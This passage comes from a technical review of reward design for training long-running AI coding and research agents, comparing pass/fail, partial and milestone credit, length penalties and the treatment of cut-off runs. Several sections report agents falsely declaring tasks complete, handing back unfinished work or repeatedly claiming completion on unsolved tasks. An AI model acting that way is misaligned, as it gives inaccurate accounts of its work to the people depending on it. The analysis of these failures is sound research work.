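The largest model won medals on twice as many tasks with the tiered reward, but the difference was only six tasks versus three. If two equally good models got different results on exactly three tasks, the same model would do better on all three one time in four. Models of the other two sizes also did better with the tiered reward, but they were tested on the same 22 tasks. When Zhou and colleagues ran the largest tiered-reward model in a different agent framework, AIDE, it won medals on 13.6% of tasks, the same as the untrained model.

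The sparse reward was also an unusually weak baseline. The test counts any medal as a success, but in training the agent earned nothing for a bronze or silver medal. A pass/fail reward for winning any medal would have matched the test, and the agent would have earned it more often.

The formatting credit added a further problem, because it could change the model even when no run reached gold. Suppose no run in a group of four reaches gold, three runs format every turn correctly and the fourth formats 90% of them correctly. Their rewards are 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.09. After GRPO's rescaling, the fourth run gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others +0.58. A true pass/fail reward would leave the model unchanged, but the sparse reward produces a full-sized update based only on formatting, even if the fourth run made the best predictions. The comparison therefore supports giving credit for results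 below gold, but it doesn't show how well pass/fail reward would have done.

### Partial credit for how far a program got

Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, used partial credit to help a very small model (3 billion parameters) produce working programs at all. They trained the model separately on each of 12 Kaggle tasks, and each attempt was a single program rather than a run of many turns.

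A frozen copy of the model added print statements to the program to report stages such as loading the data and training the predictive model. A failed program scored −10 plus 0.1 for each stage it reported, while a valid submission received its actual score on the task, generally between −1 and 1. A program that crashed after completing five stages thus got about −9.5, so the stage rewards could rank failures but still left them far below any normal valid submission.

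The researchers compared training with and without partial credit on three of the tasks, and left that credit out of the plotted scores. Average scores rose faster and levelled off sooner with partial credit. On a task of classifying images of plant diseases, one training run without it never produced a valid submission. This fits the theory, because a model that can't load the images gets no useful feedback from a score on its predictions. But three tasks are limited evidence, and faster learning doesn't necessarily mean a better final result.

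The fully trained small model beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model that received no further training, on 8 of the 12 tasks and outperformed it by an average of 22% across all 12. That result reflects partial credit and two other changes, one that gave more weight to slow-running programs and one that asked the model to improve its earlier solutions, so it is weak evidence about the effect of partial credit alone.

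### Ranking failed runs by comparing them

Partial credit can also come from comparing failed runs instead of counting tests. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a software agent's own model compared pairs of the agent's failed runs on the same task and judged which had made more progress towards the real bug, for instance by inspecting the right code or running a useful check. A statistical model combined these judgments into a ranking, and each failed run received a score between −0.15 and +0.15. Successful runs still received 1, so they always scored higher than failed ones.

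The training method didn't divide by the standard deviation, so these small scores stayed small in groups where every run failed. The table compares success rates after pass/fail training with those after training on the ranked failures. SWE-bench-Live Lite contains 300 software issues, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 contains 89 command-line tasks.

| Model and training steps | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench-Live Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
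|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, 270 steps | 31.0% → 33.2% | 7.1% → 8.7% | 7.1% → 7.9% |
| 14 billion, 400 steps | 32.1% → 34.7% | 6.3% → 8.1% | 6.7% → 8.2% |
| 32 billion, 270 steps | 34.4% → 35.5% | 7.7% → 8.6% | 4.9% → 5.6% |

The ranking did better in all nine comparisons, but the differences are small. On Terminal-Bench, it produced two to four more successes in 267 attempts. The nine results come from only three pairs of trained models, so they are not independent.

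A control experiment makes chance a less likely explanation. When failed runs received random scores of the same size, the smaller model solved 30.9% of SWE-bench Verified, about the same as with pass/fail. Ranking only the successful runs gave 32.0%, and ranking both kinds gave 33.1%, no better than ranking the failures alone. The extra comparisons lengthened training by about 20%, but pass/fail training with 48% more steps reached only 32.1%, so the extra time doesn't explain the gain.

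When ranking runs, the model saw the reference solution, which it did not see while working on the task and which pass/fail training did not use. Some of the benefit may therefore come from that solution and not from the model's ability to assess its own work. The model's judgments agreed only moderately with those of a stronger model, with a score of 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale where random choices would get about 0.5 and perfect agreement 1. Two other versions, in which the model scored all the runs in a group together or scored each run against a fixed list of criteria, brought no clear improvement in early tests.

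This design follows the advice of Masud and colleagues to use other signals only as additions to test results.

### What decides which reward wins?

Partial credit did clearly better in some of Fu and colleagues' mathematics experiments, but it made little difference in travel planning or in Pu and colleagues' AppWorld runs. Four factors could explain these differences.

**Starting success rate.** Once a model succeeds at least occasionally, its average success rate before training is a poor guide to whether pass/fail reward will work. Mathematics with 16 operations and travel planning with the smallest model started at similar rates (5.6% and 6.9%), but pass/fail training barely improved the mathematics rate and raised the travel planning rate almost fivefold. The travel planning average can include easy requests that the model often gets right, and training can build on these. In mathematics,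 the untrained model did equally well with 16 and 24 operations, which suggests that some of its correct answers were guesses. Rewarding a lucky guess doesn't teach the model to do the calculation. It therefore helps to check how many training tasks the model sometimes solves by a sound method, as well as its average success rate.

**Quality of the checks.** The intermediate results in the mathematics problems are steps toward the answer, so reaching more of them usually means being closer to it. The share of tests passed is a less reliable measure of progress, and partial credit based on it brought no lasting gain. VeRPO gives the clearest evidence that the quality of the checks matters. On Codeforces problems, its partial credit did worse than pass/fail at first, but did better once the same tests were reweighted. Even a sensible score can be too noisy to help. In *Toward Training Superintelligent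 Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), one model learned both to plant bugs in software and to fix them. Adding the rate at which the bugs were solved to the bug-planting reward had almost no advantage over only checking that the bugs were valid.

The experiments show no consistent relationship between model size and how much these rewards help. Ranking failed runs helped the 14-billion-parameter model more than the 32-billion-parameter one, while the tiered Kaggle reward had its largest effect on the largest model. Larger models tend to start with higher success rates, as in travel planning, so a difference between sizes may reflect how often each model already succeeds rather than size itself.

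In mathematics, partial credit's lead grew as problems lengthened from 8 to 16 operations but vanished at 24, where only credit for individual segments still helped. Partial credit may therefore help more as tasks get longer, but only up to a point, beyond which milestone rewards may work better. The agent experiments were too short to test this. The travel examples averaged about nine tool calls, the Kaggle runs had at most 20 turns, and the runs in the ranking experiment had at most 40. The longest runs in a matched comparison were half-hour ones on whole repositories, where Cui and colleagues found that milestone credit helped. Nobody has yet published a matched comparison on tasks that take an agent several hours.

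## When does each reward make carrying on worth more than stopping?

A small calculation illustrates which rewards give an agent an incentive to keep working. The numbers are invented, and the calculation doesn't come from any of the papers.

Let $R_{\text{stop}}$ be the reward if the agent hands the task back now and $R_{\text{go}}$ the reward if it keeps working. Let $c$ be the cost of continuing, in units of reward. Continuing is worth more than stopping if

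$$E[R_{\text{go}}] - R_{\text{stop}} > c$$

where $E$ is the average over the ways the rest of the run could go.

Suppose an agent working on a billing migration has 10 of 20 checks passing, and continuing carries a penalty of 0.1. If it continues, it has a 5% chance of passing all 20 checks, and on average it passes four more. Under pass/fail reward, the expected gain is 0.05, which is less than the penalty, so stopping is better. Under partial credit, the expected gain is 4/20, or 0.20, so continuing is better.

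When 19 of the 20 checks pass and the agent has a 60% chance of fixing the last one, carrying on is now worth more under pass/fail reward than under partial credit. The expected gain is 0.6 under pass/fail, but only 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 under partial credit, where each check is worth 0.05.

| Position | Pass/fail | Partial credit | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 checks | 0.05, stop | 0.20, continue | 0.125, continue |
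| 19 of 20 checks | 0.60, continue | 0.03, stop | 0.315, continue |

Pass/fail reward therefore encourages the agent to abandon a half-finished job, while partial credit encourages it to submit a nearly finished job without completing it. Nearly finished jobs are common. When Mehta and colleagues tested their untrained model on DeepSWE, the median failed run passed 86% of the tests of new behaviour.

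The last column shows a mixed reward, half pass/fail and half share of checks passed, which makes continuing worthwhile in both positions. With a weight $w$ on pass/fail, the gains are $0.20 - 0.15w$ and $0.03 + 0.57w$, so continuing is worthwhile in both for any weight between about 0.12 and 0.67. Tencent's earlier rule for T1, which gave 1 for success and otherwise 0.4 times the share of checks passed, is equivalent to a mixture with $w = 0.6$, with gains of 0.11 and 0.37. But at a cost of 0.2, no weight makes continuing worthwhile at 10 checks.

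Milestone credit increases the value of carrying on by as much as partial credit does if the agent keeps the credit when the run ends, but adds nothing if the developer takes it back.

Training approximates this calculation without the agent doing it, because runs that stopped and runs that continued from similar positions earn different rewards. This works only if the sampled runs include both kinds. If every run stops at 10 checks, the rewards don't show what further work would have earned.

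### If continuing costs nothing

If there is no penalty for continuing, pass/fail reward gives the agent no reason to quit a failing run, because stopping earns 0 and continuing can't earn less, however small the chance of success. Partial credit gives no reason to quit either, as long as further work doesn't undo earlier progress. If the agent still hands the task back early under these conditions, there must be another cause.

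An agent may stop early because every run of a task fails under pass/fail reward, so the update doesn't make stopping early any less likely. It may also have learned the habit in earlier training, for instance on short tasks where a quick answer was usually right.

*FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes handbacks that fit either explanation. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter coding agent at Microsoft Research with a reward of 0 for every failed run, whatever its length, so quitting gained the agent nothing. In some failures after turn 80, the agent had found the right files and acknowledged that its fix was incomplete, but submitted it anyway, often after judging the task too hard. These late failures were the rarest kind, and premature endings made up only 7% of all failures. Most failures came from mistakes in reasoning, such as fixing the wrong cause.

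The third cause is a false belief that the work is done. Suppose the agent has passed 17 checks but is 95% sure that it has passed all 20. Under pass/fail reward, it expects a reward of 0.95 if it stops, though it would actually get 0. It therefore believes further work can add at most 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 penalty for continuing. Removing the penalty would make another round of testing worthwhile for this agent, but not for one that is certain it has passed every check.

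Mehta and colleagues found that their untrained model often declared a task complete without checking every requirement. In one task, default parameter values had to work in both anonymous and named functions. The model's code handled only anonymous functions, and its tests covered only those too, so the task looked complete when the tests passed. An agent that wrongly stops with 17 checks passed loses the whole reward under pass/fail but only 0.15 under partial credit. Pass/fail therefore gives the agent a stronger incentive to check whether it has really finished, provided that some other run of the task succeeds.

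### When further work puts earned credit at risk

A gate adds a reason to stop, because an agent with partial credit can lose all of it by breaking an old feature. Let $g$ be the chance that further work leaves an old test broken, and suppose this is independent of progress on the new checks. With 10 checks passed, the agent can stop with a reward of 0.50 or continue for an average reward of $0.70(1-g)$. Even with no other penalty for continuing, it should stop if $g$ is above about 29%.

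At 19 checks, stopping earns 0.95 and carrying on earns an expected $0.98(1-g)$, so the threshold for $g$ falls to 3%. An agent that might break refunds while fixing the dropped connection should usually leave the connection broken. It should always try the fix under pass/fail reward, because it has no credit to lose. Under the half-and-half mixture with the same gate, it should try unless the risk is above 40%.

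A milder penalty also helps. SWE-MILE's progress score falls by only 0.105 if the agent breaks one of 100 old tests. If partial credit used that deduction instead of the gate, the threshold at 19 checks would be 29%.

The agent can lower the risk by running the old tests after each edit and undoing any edit that breaks one. But in about half of Mehta and colleagues' repository tasks, the agent can't run all the tests of existing behaviour, because some are hidden ones written by the task's author. Once the agent has broken something, the gate instead favours carrying on, because the run is worth 0 as it stands and repairing the damage recovers all the earlier credit.

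### Where the cost comes from

In training, the cost of continuing can come from a length penalty, from discounting or from a limit on turns or time.

The simplest **length penalties** apply only near the limit. *WebSeer* (2025), which trains search agents, deducts nothing for early turns, up to a safe length. The deduction then rises in a straight line to 1 at the hard limit, so a run that reaches the limit loses as much as a fully correct answer earns. WebSeer also multiplies the correctness score by a fixed factor for each answer the agent submits, so an agent that submits early and tries again earns less.

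For long tasks, a penalty that flattens out is less likely to cause early handbacks. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the coding-tool company Cursor, uses

$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}$$

where $x$ is a weighted sum of the text, tool calls and turns in a run, and $k$ and $q$ set the curve. An extra unit of effort costs about $(1+kx)^{-q}$. With $k = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, for example, that is 1 at the start, 0.30 after 10 units and 0.10 after 100. Cursor's reasoning is that extra effort matters more to a user waiting for a simple edit than on a task that takes hundreds of tool calls.

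Any length penalty on failed runs can teach an agent to fail quickly. Suppose all eight runs of a task fail under pass/fail reward. Seven worked for a long time and were penalised 0.10 each, and one quit at once and was penalised 0.02. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the run that quit gets an advantage of +2.65, as much as a lone success gets without penalties. Cursor leaves out the division because it magnifies small differences in behaviour when all runs are equally correct.

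Kim and colleagues avoid the problem by penalising only successful runs. A run that solves the task with $n$ tokens (units of text) earns

$$R = 1 - \alpha\ln(n/N)$$

if $n$ is above a free allowance $N$, and 1 otherwise, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. A failed run earns 0 at any length, so an agent that hasn't solved the task can't gain by stopping early. They also discard groups in which every run succeeded or every run failed, so differences in length alone never cause an update. They introduced the penalty in the third of five training rounds because runs kept getting longer. It limited the growth without a noticeable loss of performance.

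*Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents, does the reverse and penalises idling, looping and reaching the cap only in unsuccessful runs. If the penalty for reaching the cap is 0.1, an agent with a 5% chance of success has an expected penalty of 0.095 if it works until the cap, and one with a 60% chance has an expected penalty of 0.04. The rule therefore discourages carrying on most when success is least likely. A floor of zero on the reward of valid runs weakens this effect, since the penalty can't lower the reward of a run with no other credit.

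Some penalties have little effect on when an agent stops. In *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026), a coding agent loses credit for very long responses within a turn and for failed tool calls. Another short, valid turn costs nothing, so the agent learns to be concise without learning to quit. *SearchArt* (2026) goes further and penalises very short runs, which makes an early handback more expensive. (Penalties can also misfire, as when one that Yang and colleagues tried made runs longer.)

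**Discounting** at a factor of 0.99 per turn cuts a reward that arrives 100 turns later to 37% of its value. Under pass/fail reward, discounting never justifies quitting a failing run, because stopping earns nothing. Under partial credit, continuing delays the credit the agent has already earned and so reduces its value. With 19 checks passed, the agent can stop and receive 0.95, or continue and receive 0.98 on average before discounting, so trying to pass the last check is worthwhile only if it takes no more than three turns. With 10 checks passed, continuing is worthwhile for up to 33 turns. Yang and colleagues used no discounting for T1.

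The way an update averages over text can also favour long or short runs. The original version of GRPO divides each run's contribution by its length, so an action in a failed run of 100 turns gets about a tenth of the penalty it would get in a failed run of 10. Actions in long successful runs also get less reinforcement. Cursor removed the division to avoid this length bias. *Long-MDR* weights every run equally so that long runs don't dominate the update.

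**Turn and time limits** can remove the reward for a run that doesn't end properly, though they don't penalize individual turns. Kim and colleagues first used software that required the agent to call a finish action. About 96% of the untrained model's runs reached the turn limit, often without submitting anything. They then switched to simpler software, which has different tools and treats any reply without a tool call as the final answer. The same model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 8.3% to 37.2%. A much larger model scored 66.5% with both, so the difficulty of ending a run correctly probably affects small models most.

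### What happens to runs that hit the limit

Suppose six of eight runs on a migration task hand it back early with 10 checks passed, and the other two run out of time with 16 passed. Under pass/fail reward, all eight earn 0. Under partial credit, whether training discourages handing the task back early depends on how the developer treats the two runs that timed out.

| Treatment of the two long runs | Advantage of each early handback | Advantage of each long run |
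|---|---|---|
| Scored as they stand | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| Scored as they stand, kept in the average but not in the update | −0.58 | none |
| Left out of both | 0 | none |
| Given 0, kept in the average but not in the update | +0.58 | none |
| Given 0 and kept in both | +0.58 | −1.73 |

Only the first treatment reinforces the long attempts. The last two reinforce the early handbacks, although those runs did less work.

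Cursor keeps runs that exceed the maximum length in the update, because small experiments showed no benefit from dropping them. Kim and colleagues also keep them, but a run that solves the task and then hits a limit earns only 0.5, which teaches the agent to stop once the task is solved. A run that hits a limit without a solution earns 0, the same as one that hands the task back early.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues for dropping cut-off runs from the update, since training would otherwise penalise correct work only because the run hit the limit before finishing. Mehta and colleagues leave such runs out. This protects a promising long attempt from a penalty, but it also withholds the reinforcement that the attempt would have earned with 16 checks. An early handback stays in the update and can earn a positive advantage if other handbacks did worse.

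In the travel-planning experiments, Wu and colleagues drop overlong runs from the update but keep them in the group's average. A run that hits the limit before writing a plan would normally meet no criteria and score 0, which would lower the average and make finished plans look better, as in the fourth row of the table. This favours handing in a poor plan over running out of tokens. The effect was probably small, because training allowed 30,000 tokens and the successful runs used for imitation averaged 10,300.

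Dropping cut-off runs can also make runs longer, because a poor run that reaches the limit isn't penalized. *Part I* (2025), a study of training techniques for reasoning models, found clear benefits from dropping cut-off answers at a limit of 8,000 tokens. At 20,000 tokens, models trained this way tended to write longer answers, and the dropped answers were mostly unproductive. The study looked at single answers to reasoning problems, but the incentive is the same for agents.

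Long agent runs also fail more often. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) reports that failed runs averaged 34,988 tokens during GRPO training, compared with 24,592 for successful ones. Harder tasks may explain much of the gap, but it still suggests that dropping the longest runs removes more failures than successes. *AgentCPM-Explore* (2026) filters out very long failures because the mistake could be anywhere in the run. It also excludes very short successes from its main training set. Both filters make training favour long attempts.

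A run can also reach the limit for reasons unrelated to persistence. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, the software that summarises a run's history when it outgrows the model's memory failed in 98.3% of attempts. Agents then repeated earlier work, the average run grew from 22 to 30 turns, and more runs hit the time limit. Penalising those runs would have taught the agent little about when to stop.

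For T1, Yang and colleagues start about 560 runs per training step, keep the first 512 to finish and cancel the rest. In one step they measured, this cancelled 48 of 561 runs, or 8.6%. The cancelled runs come disproportionately from the hardest kinds of task. With only one run per task, cancelling a run also removes its task from that step.

Cancelling unfinished runs works against long attempts whatever the reward. If one agent works on a hard migration for an hour and another hands it back after ten minutes, the second run is much more likely to be included in the training update. The training data for hard tasks then comes mostly from runs that ended early. Graded scoring can't correct this, because a cancelled run never gets a score. Yang and colleagues accept the bias to keep training steps short and are working on continuing unfinished runs in later steps.

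Another option is to restart long runs. *LexiHorizon* (2026) restarts a search run when it passes 32,768 tokens, up to three times. This reduced the number of extremely long runs, but changed accuracy by anywhere from −2.3 to +1.9 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. Developers can also raise the time limit in stages as training proceeds.

### Scoring a run before it ends

Long runs are expensive for the developer too, which is a reason to cut them short in training. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) predicts the final result from the first part of a run. It aims to estimate the probability that the unfinished run will succeed, which is the same probability the stopping model needs. A critic also estimates this, but it has to learn from finished runs as training proceeds. The paper's method, Contextual Early Reward (CER), uses written criteria instead.

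Before training, a strong model compares earlier runs of each task whose test results are known. It writes criteria that distinguish good runs from bad ones, such as whether the agent reproduced the bug, and a search procedure adjusts the criteria's weights to match the test results. During training, the agent starts eight runs of a task, each limited to 40 turns. A cheaper judge model rates what each run has done so far on every criterion, and the weighted mean of these ratings is the run's score. The run's advantage is its score minus the group's average. If the judge can't tell the runs apart, or their scores are too close, the method discards the group and samples another.

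Yao and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 250 issues from SWE-bench Verified and tested it on 200 others, repeating this with three different splits.

| Training | Success rate on test issues |
|---|---|
| None | 44.5% |
| Complete runs, final test results | 49.7% |
| Complete runs, but updating only the first 40 turns | 49.8% |
| CER, runs stopped at 40 turns | 51.6% |

CER also used 52.7% fewer tokens during training, including the judge's. That figure excludes collecting the earlier runs and writing the criteria. The 1.9-point lead is small, and the reported margins of error cover repeated tests of the trained models but not differences between training runs. The two versions with complete runs used the share of tests passed as their reward, so the comparison is with partial credit, not pass/fail.

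Part of the benefit may come from having more groups in which the rewards differ. CER discarded 9.9% of groups, while training on complete runs lost 34.3% because all their rewards were equal. The third row of the table shows that concentrating the updates on early turns isn't enough by itself. When two runs had different test results, however, the judge ranked them in the right order only 60.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

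After training, software rather than the agent can also use early scores to decide which runs are worth continuing. In a separate experiment, software extended several runs in steps of 20 turns and stopped extending any run whose rating from the judge fell after a step. It then let the most promising run finish. With Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, the chosen run succeeded on 67.6% of issues. The best of the other selection methods, which chose among completed runs, reached 63.4%, and random choice reached 58.6%.

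Early prediction works partly because agents rarely change course. Yao and colleagues observed that their agents often recovered from opening the wrong file but seldom abandoned a wrong idea about the cause of a bug. Complete runs on these issues also averaged only 60 turns in training, so the first 40 cover much of a typical run. On Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, the first 40 turns would cover only about a sixth of the average attempt. An agent trained only on those turns would get no direct feedback on whether to hand back the migration at turn 150 or keep working.

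## Do agents trained on graded rewards work longer and finish more?

Agents leave long tasks unfinished mostly because they run out of time. Li and colleagues classified how 660 unresolved runs (those scoring below 0.95) ended on the first version of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, which had a 90-minute limit.

| How the run ended | Runs | Share | Average score of such runs, by model |
|---|---|---|---|
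| The time limit expired while the agent was working | 518 | 79% | 0.10 to 0.35 |
| The agent stopped on its own | 124 | 19% | 0.11 to 0.51 |
| The software around the agent failed | 18 | 3% | – |

The runs that hit the limit were usually far from done, so a few extra minutes would not have saved many of them. An agent that never stopped early would still have had about four fifths of these failures, and some of the 124 runs handed back early would have timed out instead.

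Models differ in how much of the task they leave unfinished when they stop. Kimi K2.6 stopped at an average score of 0.11, while Kimi K2.7 Code stopped at 0.51. Li and colleagues call 14 of the 124 early exits false finishes because the agent stopped with a score of at least 0.75. Seven of those came from different models on a single legal task, where they stopped at scores between 0.80 and 0.87 with about 20 minutes left. That task may have requirements that are unusually easy to miss. The threshold also excludes any agent that stopped at a lower score, for example 0.3, believing it had finished, so 14 is probably an undercount of the agents that wrongly thought they were done.

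Version 2.0, from October 2026, gives agents three hours on each of 77 tasks and runs the verifier every 30 minutes. Across 15 models, Li and colleagues found that 42% of solutions came after the first hour and 21% after the second. Many runs that never solved their task also kept improving. Of 693 runs with a score at 30 minutes, 267 later gained more than 0.05. Only 65 runs ended more than 0.05 below their score at 30 or 60 minutes, mainly in games and puzzles, where a bad move can undo earlier progress.

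The extra time is expensive because the agent resends its growing history to the model at every step. The third hour accounted for 51% of the spending and 21% of the solutions. At list prices, without discounts for repeated text, a solution cost $708 in the third hour and $90 in the first.

Version 2.0 can't measure how often agents hand back unfinished work, because its software rejects wrong claims of completion and makes the agent continue. If the software accepted these claims, the first one would end the run. On tasks they never solved, GPT-6 Astra claimed to be done an average of 24 times per run and MiniMax M3 an average of 58 times. Four other models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, often made their first claim only after 1.5 to 2.5 hours, and they made 3 to 14 claims per unsolved run.

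These benchmarks test models after training, so their results can't show whether the reward used in training affects when a model stops working. Three training studies provide more direct evidence.

### T1: more turns and more solved tasks

For T1, Yang and colleagues trained the same 122-billion-parameter model with either a pass/fail reward or their graded reward, which is the number of checks passed. They tested the resulting models on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

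| Reward | Starting model | Score at the start | Training tasks | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | Original model | 43.8% | 14,601 Tmax tasks | 47.2% |
| Graded | After imitation training | 49.4% | 37,484 generated tasks | 59.9% |
| Graded | After imitation training | 49.4% | 15,000 tasks selected for quality | 64.0% |

The pass/fail run started from the original model, which scored 43.8%, and never reached the 49.4% that imitation training alone had achieved. Because of that lower starting point, it is fairer to compare gains than scores. Pass/fail training added three solved tasks, and the best graded run added 13.

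Even that comparison doesn't isolate the reward, because, as Yang and colleagues point out, the runs also differ in their tasks, starting model and use of routing replay. (The T1 model activates only a few of its many sub-networks for each token, and routing replay makes the training update use the same ones that were active during the run.) The critic also differed. In the pass/fail run it had no preliminary training, and its predictions did more harm than good at 30 of the 58 recorded steps. The pass/fail score peaked at step 30, so much of that run's useful training happened with a bad critic. A pass/fail run with the same tasks, starting model and routing replay would isolate the reward, and Yang and colleagues list it as missing.

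Yang and colleagues also tried the graded reward with group-relative training, using the same 15,000 tasks and computing budget. The average reward fluctuated without a trend, and the model solved 46 of the 89 test tasks (51.7%) at both step 10 and step 20. They attribute this to the method's need for several runs of each task, which leaves fewer different tasks in each step, and to its use of a single advantage value for a whole run.

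A graded reward is therefore not enough to produce T1's improvement. However, the evidence against group-relative training is weak. At step 10, the run with a critic had solved 50 tasks, only four more than the group-relative run, and repeated tests of one checkpoint can differ by about three tasks. The run with a critic then stayed between 55.1% and 57.3% from step 20 to step 60 and made its largest gains later. The group-relative run was tested only up to step 20, so it could also have improved later.

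The finished T1 model works much longer than the models it came from. The table gives average turns per run and success rates by task difficulty.

| Model | Turns per run | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41.1 | 100% | 56% | 20% |
| After imitation training | 31.5 | 100% | 58% | 30% |
| T1, graded reward | 94.4 | 100% | 78% | 33% |

(The paper gives the turn limit of these tests as 60 in one place and 500 in another. Only the second fits an average of 94.4.)

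Training on the graded reward tripled the number of turns and led to many more solved medium tasks, but it raised the score on hard tasks by only 3 points. In six failures that Yang and colleagues examined, T1 worked for 164 to 473 turns until time ran out. GPT-5.6 Sol used 6 to 40 turns on the same tasks, though it had longer input and output limits and explicit reasoning turned on. If those six runs belong to the same test as the average, 7% of the tasks account for 15% to 30% of all turns. T1's average of 94.4 turns therefore partly reflects how long it persists with tasks it can't solve.

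During training, the average run grew from about 10 turns to 21, levelling off around step 60. The reward rose over the same period, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign that the extra turns helped the agent pass more checks. But for the final tests, they say the averages can't show whether the additional turns were productive on individual tasks.

On the first Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, where tasks are longer, imitation training raised the average graded score from 18.9 to 23.6 out of 100, and training on the graded reward raised it to 27.9. The pass/fail run rose from 18.9 to 20.3. These scores show that T1 completed more of the work, but not that it finished more tasks.

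### Surge AI: fewer steps and more solved tasks

Mehta and colleagues also found that Kimi K2.7 Code finished more tasks after training on their gated partial credit, but with shorter runs. They tested the model before and after training, using six benchmarks that share no tasks with the training data. They work at Surge AI, which produced the training tasks, so they have an interest in showing that the tasks are effective.

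| Benchmark | Solved before | Solved after | Median steps before | Median steps after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 439 of 731 | 474 of 731 | – | – |
| DeepSWE | 35 of 113 | 49 of 113 | 150 | 98 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 60 of 89 | 73 of 89 | – | – |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 1 of 74 | 8 of 66 | 102 | 78 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 0 of 66 | 5 of 66 | – | – |
| SWE-Marathon | 1 of 20 | 5 of 20 | – | – |

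SWE-Marathon is the closest of these to jobs that take many hours. Its tasks include building a complete clone of a product or reimplementing a software library, and the agent gets up to 10 hours. Experts estimate that the largest would take a person 400 hours. None of the training tasks were that large, so the increase from one solved task to five suggests that what the model learned carries over to longer work. But with 20 tasks and one run of each, two equally good models would differ by at least this much about 9% of the time. Mehta and colleagues didn't count steps on SWE-Marathon, so it is unknown whether the agent worked longer there.

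On DeepSWE, the success rate rose from 31.0%, the public leaderboard figure, to 43.4%. In Mehta and colleagues' own test, the untrained model solved only 26.5% of tasks and took a median of 150 steps. The median includes both successful and failed runs, so its 35% drop could come from quicker solutions, quicker failures or both.

The improvement across all the benchmarks is too large to be chance, but no second model was trained with pass/fail reward for comparison, so the benefit could come from the tasks, the gate or reinforcement learning in general.

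Mehta and colleagues compared pairs of runs, concentrating on tasks that only the trained model solved. In the FastAPI task, the trained model correctly placed two functions that the untrained model had misplaced, and it passed all 137 tests. In a SWE-Marathon task, the agent had to write a program that decompresses files, but it had no compressed files to test it on. The trained model first wrote a compressor, then used it to check that its decompressor recovered the original data. Checks like this directly address false finishes, but examples from newly solved tasks can't show how often the trained model still stops too early on other tasks.

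The stopping calculation suggested that partial credit gives an agent little reason to complete a nearly finished job. The agent may have learned to finish anyway for two reasons. The reward had no penalty for extra turns, so even a small gain made continuing worthwhile. The method also divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so if seven runs of the billing migration pass 19 checks and one passes all 20, the last check matters as much as it would under pass/fail reward.

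### KLong: longer runs from imitation

A model can learn to work much longer without any reward. *KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained a 106-billion-parameter model to reproduce machine-learning research papers. The agent reads a paper, writes the code and runs the experiments, and a judge model scores the result against a rubric. A full attempt takes around 12 hours.

The researchers first trained the model to imitate thousands of runs by Claude 4.5 Sonnet. These runs were too long to fit into the model's context, so they cut them into overlapping pieces and put the part where the agent reads the paper at the start of each piece. On the 20 papers of the PaperBench benchmark, this training lengthened the average run from 115 turns to 733 and from 1.5 hours to 8.9, and raised the average score from 38.6% to 55.9%.

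Liu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, with the rubric score as partial credit. They stopped the training runs after two hours in the first stage, four in the second and six in the third, because full-length runs would have taken too long. The score rose to 57.3%, 58.7% and 62.6% respectively, a total gain of 6.67 points. They attribute the gain to the longer limits, but each stage also added more training, and they didn't test the same amount of training at a fixed limit.

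This reward probably didn't teach the agent to avoid handing work back early. Most training runs started together and continued until the time limit, when the judge scored whatever the agent had produced. If nearly every run in a group lasts two hours, the reward can favour the run that accomplished most in that time, but there are few early handbacks to penalise. During the early part of a run, the software around the agent also disabled the tool for ending the task, so the agent couldn't hand back its work in the first few minutes, whatever it had learned.

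KLong's best result on any of the 20 test papers was 82.1%, so a pass/fail reward for meeting every criterion would probably have been zero in almost every run. Partial credit makes training on this task possible. But PaperBench measures how much of a paper the agent reproduced, so the 6.67-point gain means the agent completed more of the work without finishing more reproductions.

KLong's gains on shorter tasks were small. It solved 314 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, up from 304 for the model that had only imitated long runs, and 8 of 48 hard terminal tasks, up from 7.

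### No matched comparison of handback rates

None of the studies examined here trained agents on two different rewards, with everything else equal, and compared how often they handed back unfinished work. The T1 runs differ in too many ways, and neither Surge AI nor the KLong project trained a pass/fail version. Kim and colleagues counted premature endings for FrogNano, but under only one reward.

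The closest matched evidence comes from the SWE-MILE experiment on fixing software issues. Training on the final result alone made the agent's runs longer, while adding milestone credit kept them about as short as the untrained model's and helped the agent fix more issues.

T1 and Surge AI's model both finished more work, but T1 took three times as many turns and Surge AI's model took a third fewer. The number of turns is therefore a poor indicator of whether an agent gives up too early.

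### Why turn counts are a poor measure of persistence

Suppose two agents each need to run 12 commands to prepare the billing service for migration. One puts all 12 into a script and runs it in a single turn. The other runs one command per turn and reads each output, so it takes 12 times as many turns to do the same work.

Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, separate two things that make a terminal task long. Its work is the number of operations it requires. Its depth is the number of turns that have to happen one after another, because the agent can choose the next commands only after it has read the previous output. Formally, the depth is

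$$D^* = \min_{\pi}\,\max_{e}\; n_{\pi}(e)$$

where $\pi$ is a strategy for choosing commands, $e$ is a possible starting state of the environment and $n_\pi(e)$ is the number of turns the strategy needs from that state. The possible states differ in details that the instruction leaves open, such as software versions and default settings. The depth is thus the smallest number of turns that is enough whatever the agent finds.

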